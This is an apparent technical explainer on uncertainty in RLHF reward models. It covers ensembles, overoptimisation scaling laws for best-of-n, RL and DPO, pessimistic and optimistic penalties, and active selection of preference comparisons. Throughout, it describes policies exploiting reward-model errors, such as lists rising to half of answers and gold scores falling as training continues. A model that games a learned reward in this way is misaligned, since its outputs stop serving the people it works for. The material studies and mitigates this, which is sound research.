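An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members make different errors. To find out how often they do, Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models from scratch, five at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text they were trained on. The researchers then trained five reward models from each language model, using different seeds for the preference training, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

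On ordinary held-out pairs, the accuracies of the 25 models typically varied by about 1 percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but they also shared errors. They gave high scores to answers that another model from their run had chosen, while models from other runs scored those answers much lower. An ensemble whose members share pretraining would therefore have underestimated its uncertainty about those answers.

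The cause is in the features. If pretraining produced a representation that barely distinguishes a true explanation from a false one, no number of heads can separate them. Suppose a fourth answer, D, mentions scattering and explains sunsets, but gets the explanation wrong. In the two-feature model, D has the same features as C, so it gets the same reward and standard error. A thousand more comparisons of C with B would make the model more certain of D's reward without correcting it.

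Separate pretraining reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because the ensemble members can still share errors. In the preference data for an assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format, so the data gave no reason to favour lists. Yet when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against five separately pretrained reward models, the share of lists rose to roughly 50% for three of the models and for the ensemble of all five. On answers unlike the training data, several reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way, and their agreement then hides the error.

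Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness, since none of these methods directly measures how far an answer is from the training data. A Bayesian last layer comes closer, because its standard error grows as an answer moves in a direction that few comparisons covered. But it measures that distance using the features of a single pretrained model, which may map C and D to the same point.

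## Training cautiously where the reward is uncertain

Training against a reward model makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, and those are the answers whose rewards the model is most likely to have overestimated. Estimates of uncertainty can help by lowering the scores that have little evidence behind them. Deciding how much to lower them is difficult because some uncertain answers are the best ones.

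### Why high scores tend to be too high

Suppose 16 answers all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 scores will average 1.77, although that answer is no better than the others. With 1,000 answers, the highest score will average 3.24, because it is the maximum over more errors of the same typical size.

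When answers do differ in quality, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this, which holds if rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed. For errors that average zero it is

$$\mathbb E[r\mid\hat r]=\bar r+(\hat r-\bar r)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

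Here r̂ is the learned reward and r̄ is the average true reward. If the two variances are equal, an answer whose learned reward is 3 above r̄ has a true reward that is, on average, only 1.5 above r̄.

Under this formula a higher score still means a better answer on average, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the learned one but would never fall. The true reward can fall only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers people compared. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

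### The curves for reward models

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

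The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, two curves described the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The peaks are at d = a/(2b) and d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at a divergence of 6.25. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching that peak means choosing among about 1,400 answers. At a divergence of 25, there would be no gain left. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve on values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data already collected.

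Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, while four passes through the same data instead of one did not change it. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's.

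More surprisingly, the size of the KL penalty did not affect the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only limited how far the policy diverged, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning had to diverge much further than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe divergence for one method may be a poor guide for the other.

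Replacing the reward model during training should help. If a run of total length d has k equal stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, and a and b stay the same, the curve predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. With b = 0.2 and d = 2, four stages would add 0.55. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

A gold reward model is always consistent, so these experiments leave out human errors, such as the summarisation raters' preference for copied sentences.

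### The curves for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but a model trained with it can also give worse answers as training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC stops pushing the two summaries in a pair apart once the margin between them reaches a fixed size. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

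With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the model diverged from the reference policy. The runs with the weakest constraint peaked after only a quarter of the data, so repeated passes through the data cannot have caused the decline. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO kept the model closer to the reference policy at the same β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

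The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also matched these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well as their curve, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as the divergence grows, but not one particular formula for it.

Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards predicted the win rate, so a falling held-out loss does not show that the answers are still improving. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the problem described earlier, that many policies fit the same comparisons equally well and some favour answers outside the data.

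### How far the data allow training to go

Neither study gave a rule for how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

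$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log 2M). Once K reaches log(pM), more divergence brings little possible benefit and more risk. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

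They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

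The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because under it a judgment on one answer provides no information about similar ones. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule gives how the limit should grow but not its value. Aouad and colleagues chose among existing answers or reweighted them, and did not train a policy.

### What the KL penalty misses

A limit on total divergence applies equally to all departures from the reference policy. In the example, the penalty for raising C from 20% to 53% and lowering the other two is the same whether people have compared C ten thousand times or never. Developers who want to be cautious about C have to raise β, which also limits changes that the comparisons firmly support.

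One remedy is to make the penalty depend on the uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues multiply each answer's log ratio, log(π/π_ref), by the variance of its estimated reward. In their example with three answers, the worst answer has by far the most uncertain reward. When the policy started with equal probabilities, ordinary optimisation made it worse in 39% of 1,000 simulations. Accounting for the variances reduced this to 0.15%.

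Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a cautious policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than its starting point. However, the theorem restricts the cautious policy to a smaller region around the reference policy, so some of the safety comes from staying closer to that policy. They acknowledge that the ordinary policy may achieve a higher reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

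They then trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language model and reward model. The cautious policies' rewards varied less from run to run. But for two of the three language models, the reward variance estimates came from prompting another model to estimate how widely scores would range across a diverse population. These estimates measure aleatoric uncertainty rather than a lack of evidence about the reward.

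### Why pessimism needs less data

Pessimism changes the reward instead of the penalty. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and V̂(π) its estimated value. Suppose w(π) is wide enough that, with high probability, the estimate for every policy is within w(π) of the truth. A pessimistic learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower bound, V̂(π) − w(π). If π* is the best policy, then

$$\begin{aligned}
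V(\hat\pi)&\ge \hat V(\hat\pi)-w(\hat\pi)\\
&\ge \hat V(\pi^\star)-w(\pi^\star)\\
&\ge V(\pi^\star)-2\,w(\pi^\star)
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last steps use the width of the bounds. The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound of all policies, including π*. The shortfall is at most 2w(π*), so the data only need to cover the best policy well. If the learner maximises V̂ alone, the same steps give a limit of w(π*) + w(π̂), which can be very large because very few comparisons may cover π̂.

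Suppose C's estimated reward is 2, give or take 0.2, and a fourth answer full of bold type has an estimate of 2.5, give or take 4. If the fourth answer's true reward is −1, picking the highest estimate yields about 3 less than picking C. A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds, 1.8 and −1.5, and picks C. Adding more badly measured answers would not change its choice. But pessimism doesn't help if the best answer is badly measured, because its lower bound may fall below that of a mediocre but well-measured answer.

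Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a pessimistic policy can outperform one that trusts the best-fitting reward. In their counterexample, the reward has two unknown weights. Many comparisons measure one weight, but only one measures the other. There is at least a 26% chance that this single comparison favours the worse answer, and the policy that trusts the best-fitting weights then tends to miss the best answer. Its average loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons measure the first weight, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero. The result is for linear rewards. For a neural network, nobody can guarantee that w(π) is wide enough.

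### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Developers who use several reward models need to combine their scores into one for each answer. Hahami and colleagues trace three common rules for doing this to 2024 work by Coste and colleagues: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple λ of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three approximate a single formula.

Imagine an adversary who wants an answer's reward to look as low as possible. The ensemble gives a distribution p over that reward. The adversary may replace it with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. Let Q* be p reweighted by exp(−r/β). The adversary's total can then be rearranged in the same way as the training objective earlier:

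$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^\star)$$

The last term is never negative and is zero when Q equals Q*, so the lowest total is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², it is exactly

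$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The five reward models from the previous section gave C scores of 4.4, 3.2, 2.0, 0.8 and −0.4. With β = 1, the adversary puts 70% of the weight on the fifth model, which lowers C's average score from 2 to 0.10. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.75 gives C a cautious reward of 0.85. The next table applies each rule to the example. The second-to-last column gives the policy's expected reward if the ensemble's means are the true rewards, and the last column gives it if the fifth model is right and C is a bad answer.

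| Rule | Score of B | Score of C | Probability of C | Reward if the means are right | Reward if the fifth model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 20% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 2.00 | 53% | 1.35 | −0.04 |
| Exact formula | 0.96 | 0.85 | 27% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Mean minus variance/2 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | −0.40 | 11% | 0.69 | 0.23 |

All three cautious rules rank B above C, although C's mean score is twice B's. If the fifth model is right, training with any of these rules improves the policy, while training on the mean makes it worse. If the mean scores are right, the cautious rules miss much of the possible gain, and training on the minimum leaves the policy slightly worse than no training.

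These scores set A to 0 in every model, and that choice affects the result. If the zero point is instead the reference policy's average reward, the exact formula scores C at 0.60 and B at 0.29, so C is ahead again. The variance penalty scores both at 0.29, and only the minimum still ranks B above C. With C set to 0, the policy would produce C 74% of the time under the exact formula, more often than with no caution. Developers therefore need to fix the zero point before they choose a rule.

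Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as a default because small ensembles provide little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. But the penalty can be far too harsh when β is small. At β = 0.5, it gives C a score of −1.6, lower than any of the five models' scores, while the exact formula gives 0.36. The theory does not require the adversary's β to match the KL penalty's, so developers still have to decide how cautious to be.

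It also does not show that caution is right. Hahami and colleagues start from Bayesian assumptions instead of an adversary and derive the same formula with the signs reversed, which raises the reward of uncertain answers. With that formula, C would score 3.15. Pessimism makes sense when a bad policy would be harmful and no more comparisons will be collected.

### What ensembles achieve in practice

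Hahami and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced the exploitation of reward errors. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for best-of-n and PPO, but found that ensembles did not eliminate this exploitation. Taking the minimum score sometimes worked less well than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike, probably because the minimum uses only the lowest score.

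A more basic limit is that an ensemble cannot correct errors that all its members share, such as the overrated lists described earlier. If five models all overrate lists by 1, the mean, the minimum and the exact formula also overrate them by 1. The variance is zero, so the variance penalty has no effect.

### Caution within DPO

DPO has no separate reward to lower, but developers can make its loss more cautious. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier approaches and adds a third.

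*Chi-squared regularisation*, credited to Huang and colleagues (2024), penalises the ratio ρ = π/π_ref as well as its logarithm. It adds β/2 times the chi-squared divergence (the policy's average ρ minus 1) to the KL penalty, which changes the implicit reward from β log ρ to β(log ρ + ρ). The rest of the DPO derivation stays the same. Suppose β = 1 and one answer's estimated reward is 20 higher than that of another answer, whose probability training leaves at its reference value. The KL penalty alone allows the first answer to become about 485 million times as likely as under the reference policy, or as much more likely as it can be without its probability exceeding 1. With the extra term, the limit is about 18 times.

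This is another form of pessimism if the compared answers came from the reference policy. With n comparisons, an answer with reference probability q appears about nq times, so the variance of its estimated reward is roughly proportional to 1/(nq). Averaged over a policy's answers, this variance is proportional to the average of ρ divided by n, so penalising ρ penalises uncertainty. This reasoning fails when other models wrote the answers, because an answer can then be rare under the reference policy but common in the data. In UltraFeedback, for example, some answers came from GPT-4.

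A second approach, from Liu and colleagues (2024), adds a supervised loss, −log π(y_w | x), for answers that the data cover well, such as the preferred ones. If people compared only A and B, DPO's loss does not depend on the probability of C, but the supervised loss falls whenever probability moves from C to A or B. However small its weight, the supervised loss will drive C's probability towards zero if training lasts long enough. This protects the policy if C is false, but if C is good, the policy loses its best answer. For both approaches, theorists have proved guarantees that depend only on how well the data cover a good policy, but the proofs require some knowledge of the distribution the answers came from.

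The method that Barla and colleagues propose, PEPO, avoids this requirement. It divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly more conservative DPO loss. To answer a prompt, it gives each answer the lowest probability that any member assigns, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and another gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the minimums are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaled, they become 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. (PEPO first adjusts each member's probabilities so that their implicit rewards have comparable zero points, which this calculation leaves out.)

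A real model has too many possible answers to rescale over all of them, so the system samples instead. It draws an answer from the first policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by the first policy's probability. It always accepts A and B but accepts C only a fifth of the time, so 60% of draws succeed. When the members' probabilities overlap very little, most draws fail and the system needs many attempts. PEPO can also combine the probabilities token by token, which takes less computation but is only approximate.

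Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Their guarantee covers only a finite list of prompts and answers, with no sharing of weights between them. The adapters all modify the same language model, so they may share its errors, and each learns from only part of the data.

### Caution when choosing among several answers

Best-of-n sampling also overoptimises as n grows, and caution is easy to add because it requires no change to the policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The language model generates these answers, so they need no human labels. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual kinds of answer than for familiar ones. The system subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's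 reward, then picks the answer with the highest result.

They tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using questions that have a correct answer. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any number of samples, and the second is the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
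| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the source of the prompts used to train the predictor. On the other two sets, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This suggests that the reward model scored answers to those questions poorly, so the large improvement there does not show that combining caution with a reasonably good reward model would help as much. On open-ended requests, the most typical answer may also be dull.

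Prediction error measures how unusual an answer is rather than how wrong its reward is, so an original and correct solution gets the same penalty as nonsense. Yu and colleagues make a related criticism of a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original model's. They argue that the method is too conservative because it penalises every unusual answer, including those whose rewards are accurate.

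Too much caution also limits what developers can learn next. In the example, the policy trained on the minimum seldom gives C, so new pairs drawn from that policy add little evidence about it. The penalty on C then stays in place unless someone deliberately collects comparisons that include C.

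## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Developers who can still collect judgments can also use estimates of uncertainty to find the answers for which the evidence is weakest and ask people about those. This takes more work than training on one dataset, and much of the benefit may come from simply continuing to collect comparisons of the current model's answers.

### From one batch to directed selection

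The options differ in who writes the answers and how often the model trains:

| Option | Source of the answers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed batch | Reference policy or other models | Once, after all judgments are in |
| Repeated batches | Policy from the previous round | After each large batch |
| Continuous collection | Current policy | After each small batch |
| Directed selection | Current policy, with a rule that picks the pair | After each small batch |

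The first option is offline and the other three are online. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), developers usually settle for a fixed batch because human judgments are expensive and slow to collect. Most experiments with continuous collection therefore use a reward model or another language model as the judge.

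Asghari and colleagues note that when comparisons are collected in repeated batches, shorter rounds improve the result. But their version trains a new reward model and policy from scratch in every round, so shorter rounds also require more computation. Continuous collection avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing weights after each batch.

Developers who train in rounds also have to choose a reference policy. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and also uses it as the reference, the changes accumulate. In the running example with β = 1, one exact round gives C 53% of the time. Three rounds with a moving reference multiply the original odds by exp(3r) instead of exp(r), which gives C 93% of the time, the same as one round with β = 1/3. Kim and colleagues warn that with enough rounds the model collapses onto its highest-scoring answer, and they recommend keeping the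 original reference policy.

### Why fresh answers help

In 2024, Tang and colleagues studied the gap between online and offline methods. Asghari and colleagues cite this study as showing a clear advantage for online methods. They say the advantage arises because fresh sampling keeps improving the answers being compared.

Suppose the reference policy gives answer C twice in a thousand answers, C's reward is 2, and every other answer has a reward of 0. Of 10,000 random pairs, about 40 include C, and those 40 judgments are enough to show that C is much better than the rest. If training with β = 0.5 reaches the optimum, C's share rises to about 10%, and about 1,900 of the next 10,000 pairs include C. With only 100 pairs in the first batch, there would be a 67% chance that none included C. If that happened, the second batch would be no more informative than the first.

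Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this for DPO, assuming Bradley-Terry choices and a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. Let r_k be the distance between the policy's weights and the optimal weights after k rounds, and let C(r) measure how poorly a policy at distance r or less can cover the optimal policy's answers. With n comparisons per round, the distance after the next round satisfies roughly

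$$r_{k+1}^2\ \propto\ \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

As the weights get closer to the optimum, coverage improves, which makes the next batch more informative. The first batch must be large enough to start this process. If the weights start within a distance R of the optimum, bringing them within ε with a fixed batch takes a number of comparisons proportional to C(R)/ε² in the worst case. Repeated rounds take only about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε). With C(R) = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 100,000 and about 3,900. They leave out constants and the number of features, so they do not predict the reduction in comparisons for a real model.

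The theory also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. Early batches should be large because coverage is poor, middle batches can be smaller, and the last should be large again to estimate the weights precisely.

In an experiment with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the researchers used a reward model to label pairs and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for length:

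| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over one batch | 41.3% |
| DPO, one round of fresh answers | 39.8% |
| DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

In a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, a Pythia model kept improving over five rounds of fresh answers. Five training passes over the first round's data improved the model at first, then made it worse. But five rounds also use five times as many comparisons. The experiments therefore show that new comparisons help more than repeated training on old ones, but not that fresh answers make each comparison more valuable.

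### Optimism and pessimism

The simplest online rule is to show people two answers drawn at random from the current policy, but if an answer did worse in early comparisons than it deserved, this rule is slow to correct the error.

*Optimism* adds the uncertainty to the estimated reward instead of subtracting it. Suppose early comparisons have put B's reward at 1, give or take 0.2, and C's at 0, give or take 1.5, both relative to A. The optimal policies for β = 1 are then:

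| Score used | Score of B | Score of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.0 | 0 | 13% |
| Estimate plus uncertainty | 1.2 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Estimate minus uncertainty | 0.8 | −1.5 | 4% |

The uncertainty that makes C attractive to ask about makes it unattractive to deploy. The argument for optimism mirrors the one for pessimism. Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of a policy and w(π) the width of its interval. An optimistic learner uses the policy π_t with the highest upper bound, so

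$$V(\pi^\star)\le \hat V(\pi^\star)+w(\pi^\star)\le \hat V(\pi_t)+w(\pi_t)\le V(\pi_t)+2\,w(\pi_t)$$

The shortfall is at most 2w(π_t), which depends on the interval for the policy the learner is using. The shortfall can therefore be large only while that interval is wide, and using the policy produces comparisons that narrow it. If C is bad, people soon reject it and the bonus shrinks. A pessimistic learner's shortfall is instead at most 2w(π*), which is useful when no more data will arrive but does nothing to improve the data.

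Developers can collect comparisons with an optimistic policy and release a cautious one trained on the results, provided that paid annotators, not users, see the exploratory answers.

### Thompson sampling and the most informative pair

*Thompson sampling* draws one plausible reward function at random and gives the answer with the highest score under that function. While the evidence is weak, different draws give the highest score to different answers, so the learner tries several. As evidence accumulates, the draws agree and the learner settles on the best answer.

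In the running example, the first three of the five reward models rank C highest, the fourth ties B with C, and the fifth ranks B highest. If a coin toss breaks the tie, Thompson sampling picks C 70% of the time and B 30%. To get a pair, Liu and colleagues draw again until the second answer differs from the first, so people would always compare B with C. They would never see A, because none of the five models ranks it first.

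A third rule ignores quality and looks for the pair whose result is hardest to predict for lack of evidence. It calculates the probability of each choice under every reward model and picks the pair with the largest variance. If the five models are equally likely, the variances are:

| Choice | Probability under each model | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| C over B | 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.064 |
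| C over A | 0.99, 0.96, 0.88, 0.69, 0.40 | 0.047 |
| B over A | 0.80, 0.77, 0.73, 0.69, 0.65 | 0.003 |

The rule therefore selects the comparison between B and C. A vote for B would raise the probability that the fifth model is right from 20% to 44%, and a vote for C would lower it to 8%. Comparing A and B would change the probability only to 26% or 18%.

A rule based on predicted choices can select a different comparison from one based on reward differences. The models' reward differences vary more between C and A than between C and B, so a rule based on reward differences would select C and A. But much of that variation is between gaps of 3.2 and 4.4, and people would choose C at least 96% of the time at either gap, so one vote would provide little evidence about which gap is correct.

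The rule also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If all five models predicted a 50% chance, the next vote would be completely unpredictable, but the variance would be zero, so the system would not ask for it. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a model had to label the sentiment of a comment. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

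Which rule is best depends on who makes the comparisons. When users do, both answers should be good. Liu and colleagues measure this by *regret*, which for one comparison is the best answer's reward minus the average reward of the two answers shown. Using the true rewards, comparing B with C has a regret of 0.5 and comparing A with C has a regret of 1. When annotators are paid to compare, only the quality of the final model matters. In this case, Liu and colleagues choose the first answer by Thompson sampling and the second to maximise the variance of the predicted choice between the two.

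An experiment on a summarisation task compared three rules for choosing which two answers to show people: picking both by Thompson sampling, picking the most uncertain pair, and a mix of the two. Thompson sampling for both gave people the best answers during training, and picking the most uncertain pair gave them the worst. The mixed rule produced the best final model, followed by the most uncertain pair and then Thompson sampling for both. When both answers are similarly good, a vote contains little information, and the gradient of the DPO loss is smaller too.

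### Exploration with DPO

DPO provides no uncertainty estimate, so the simplest online version, iterative DPO, doesn't use one. Xiong and colleagues analysed this approach and added an exploration policy. Kim and colleagues point out that the guarantee for that version requires more rounds as the number of features grows, and a new exploration policy in every round.

XPO (Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds an optimistic term to the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses DPO's link between policies and rewards to express optimism about the reward as a term on the policy. When the comparisons do not determine C's probability, the cautious methods described earlier keep C rare, while an optimistic term is meant to favour policies that try it. Another method, APL, keeps the ordinary loss but uses the differences between implicit rewards to choose which pairs to label.

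Active direct preference optimisation (ADPO), from Ji, He and Gu's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), requests a human label only when the model is uncertain which of two answers is better. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. In the paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, ADPO used about half as many human labels as DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so the result is better evidence that using fewer labels did not harm those abilities than that people would like the answers equally well.

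The theory behind ADPO covers a simpler algorithm with linear rewards. It assumes that, for every prompt, the best answer's reward exceeds that of any worse answer by at least Δ. With d features, the number of queries then grows at most in proportion to d²/Δ², however many prompts arrive. The algorithm needs to know Δ in advance. In language, another answer is often almost as good as the best one, which makes Δ small and the limit on queries large. Training on the model's own labels adds a risk that the theory doesn't cover, because when the model is confident but wrong, its mistake becomes a training label without a person checking it.

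ActiveDPO, from Lin and colleagues (2026), also selects comparisons while training the policy directly. Asghari and colleagues cite it among several promising methods of this type, but the versions without a reward model that they tried were only somewhat better than offline training and much worse than their online method with a reward model.

Liu and colleagues' SEA combines a direct loss with a separate ensemble of reward models, which are small heads on a frozen language model. For each prompt, the current policy writes a set of candidate answers, and the ensemble selects a pair from them by the mixed rule. The policy then trains on the judge's labels together with extra labels from randomly chosen members of the ensemble. These extra labels require no human effort and encourage the policy to propose answers that at least one member rates highly.

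The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model as the judge. At every size, training on random pairs of fresh answers beat offline training, and SEA beat random pairs, reaching the same win rate with between a fifth and half as many comparisons. XPO did slightly better than random pairs at 1 billion parameters but worse at the larger sizes. APL's clear early advantage had almost disappeared at 6.9 billion.

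Selecting comparisons well is not enough if the policy does not improve. In a further test, the researchers selected comparisons in the same way but trained only the reward models, which they used to pick the best of several answers from a fixed policy. Progress stopped once the reward models had converged, because the policy's answers never got better.

The judge in these experiments always preferred the answer with the higher score, so its labels contained no noise. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the results varied more. APL again learned quickly at first, but choosing pairs at random eventually worked better.

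### Google DeepMind's test of all four options

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026. Asghari and colleagues compared the four options in the first table, starting with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on demonstrations. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, another 1,000 to tune the algorithms and 1,000 more to evaluate them.

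A simulator, not people, made the choices. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both answers in each pair. The simulator then picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. It also evaluated the trained models by estimating how often people would prefer their answers to those of the starting model.

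All four algorithms fitted a reward model and then adjusted the policy. For two answers y and y′, the main part of the policy update is

$$\Big(\hat P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where P̂ is the reward model's predicted probability. Each pair enters in both orders. If P̂ is 0.7, the preferred answer gets a signal of +0.2 and the other −0.2. The small number ε, which the researchers call an *affirmative nudge* and use only in the online algorithms, is added to both. With an invented value of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

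Without the nudge, online training improved the model for a time, but then performance deteriorated sharply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but produced a worse final model than using the nudge did. The nudge may help because it counteracts DPO's tendency, seen earlier, to make both answers in a pair less probable.

Directed selection repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
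2. For each prompt, 100 reward heads predict the choice for all 120 possible pairs, and the system selects the pair whose predictions vary most.
3. The simulator chooses between the two answers, and the reward model and its heads train on the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on the selected pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers.
5. The policy trains on 64 more prompts using the reward model's scores alone.

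Continuous collection followed almost the same procedure but picked two of the 16 answers at random. The repeated-batch algorithm started afresh after every 25,600 choices, and the offline algorithm collected every pair from the starting model.

Drawing 16 candidates instead of two makes it much easier to find an uncommon answer. If C has fallen to 13% of the policy's answers, it appears in 25% of random pairs but in 90% of sets of 16. If C has fallen to 0.2%, these figures are 0.4% and 3%. The selection rule can therefore speed up learning about uncommon answers, but answers that the policy almost never writes will seldom be among the candidates.

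Directed selection needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline algorithm's result with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain. Only part of this gain came from the selection rule, since repeated batches and continuous collection also did much better than the offline algorithm. The tenfold figure compares two complete training recipes, which also differed in the pairs used for training. The offline algorithm trained its policy on random pairs, while the online ones also used the best and worst of 16 answers.

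Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with directed selection would match a billion offline, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each algorithm's win rate after n choices with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended both curves. The offline curve has to continue to 5,000 times the largest number of choices tested. The result is very sensitive to the exponents. A gain of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for directed selection as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.5, the projected gain would be about 70. The curve also assumes that win rates approach 100%, which may not be possible when some of the starting model's answers are already good.

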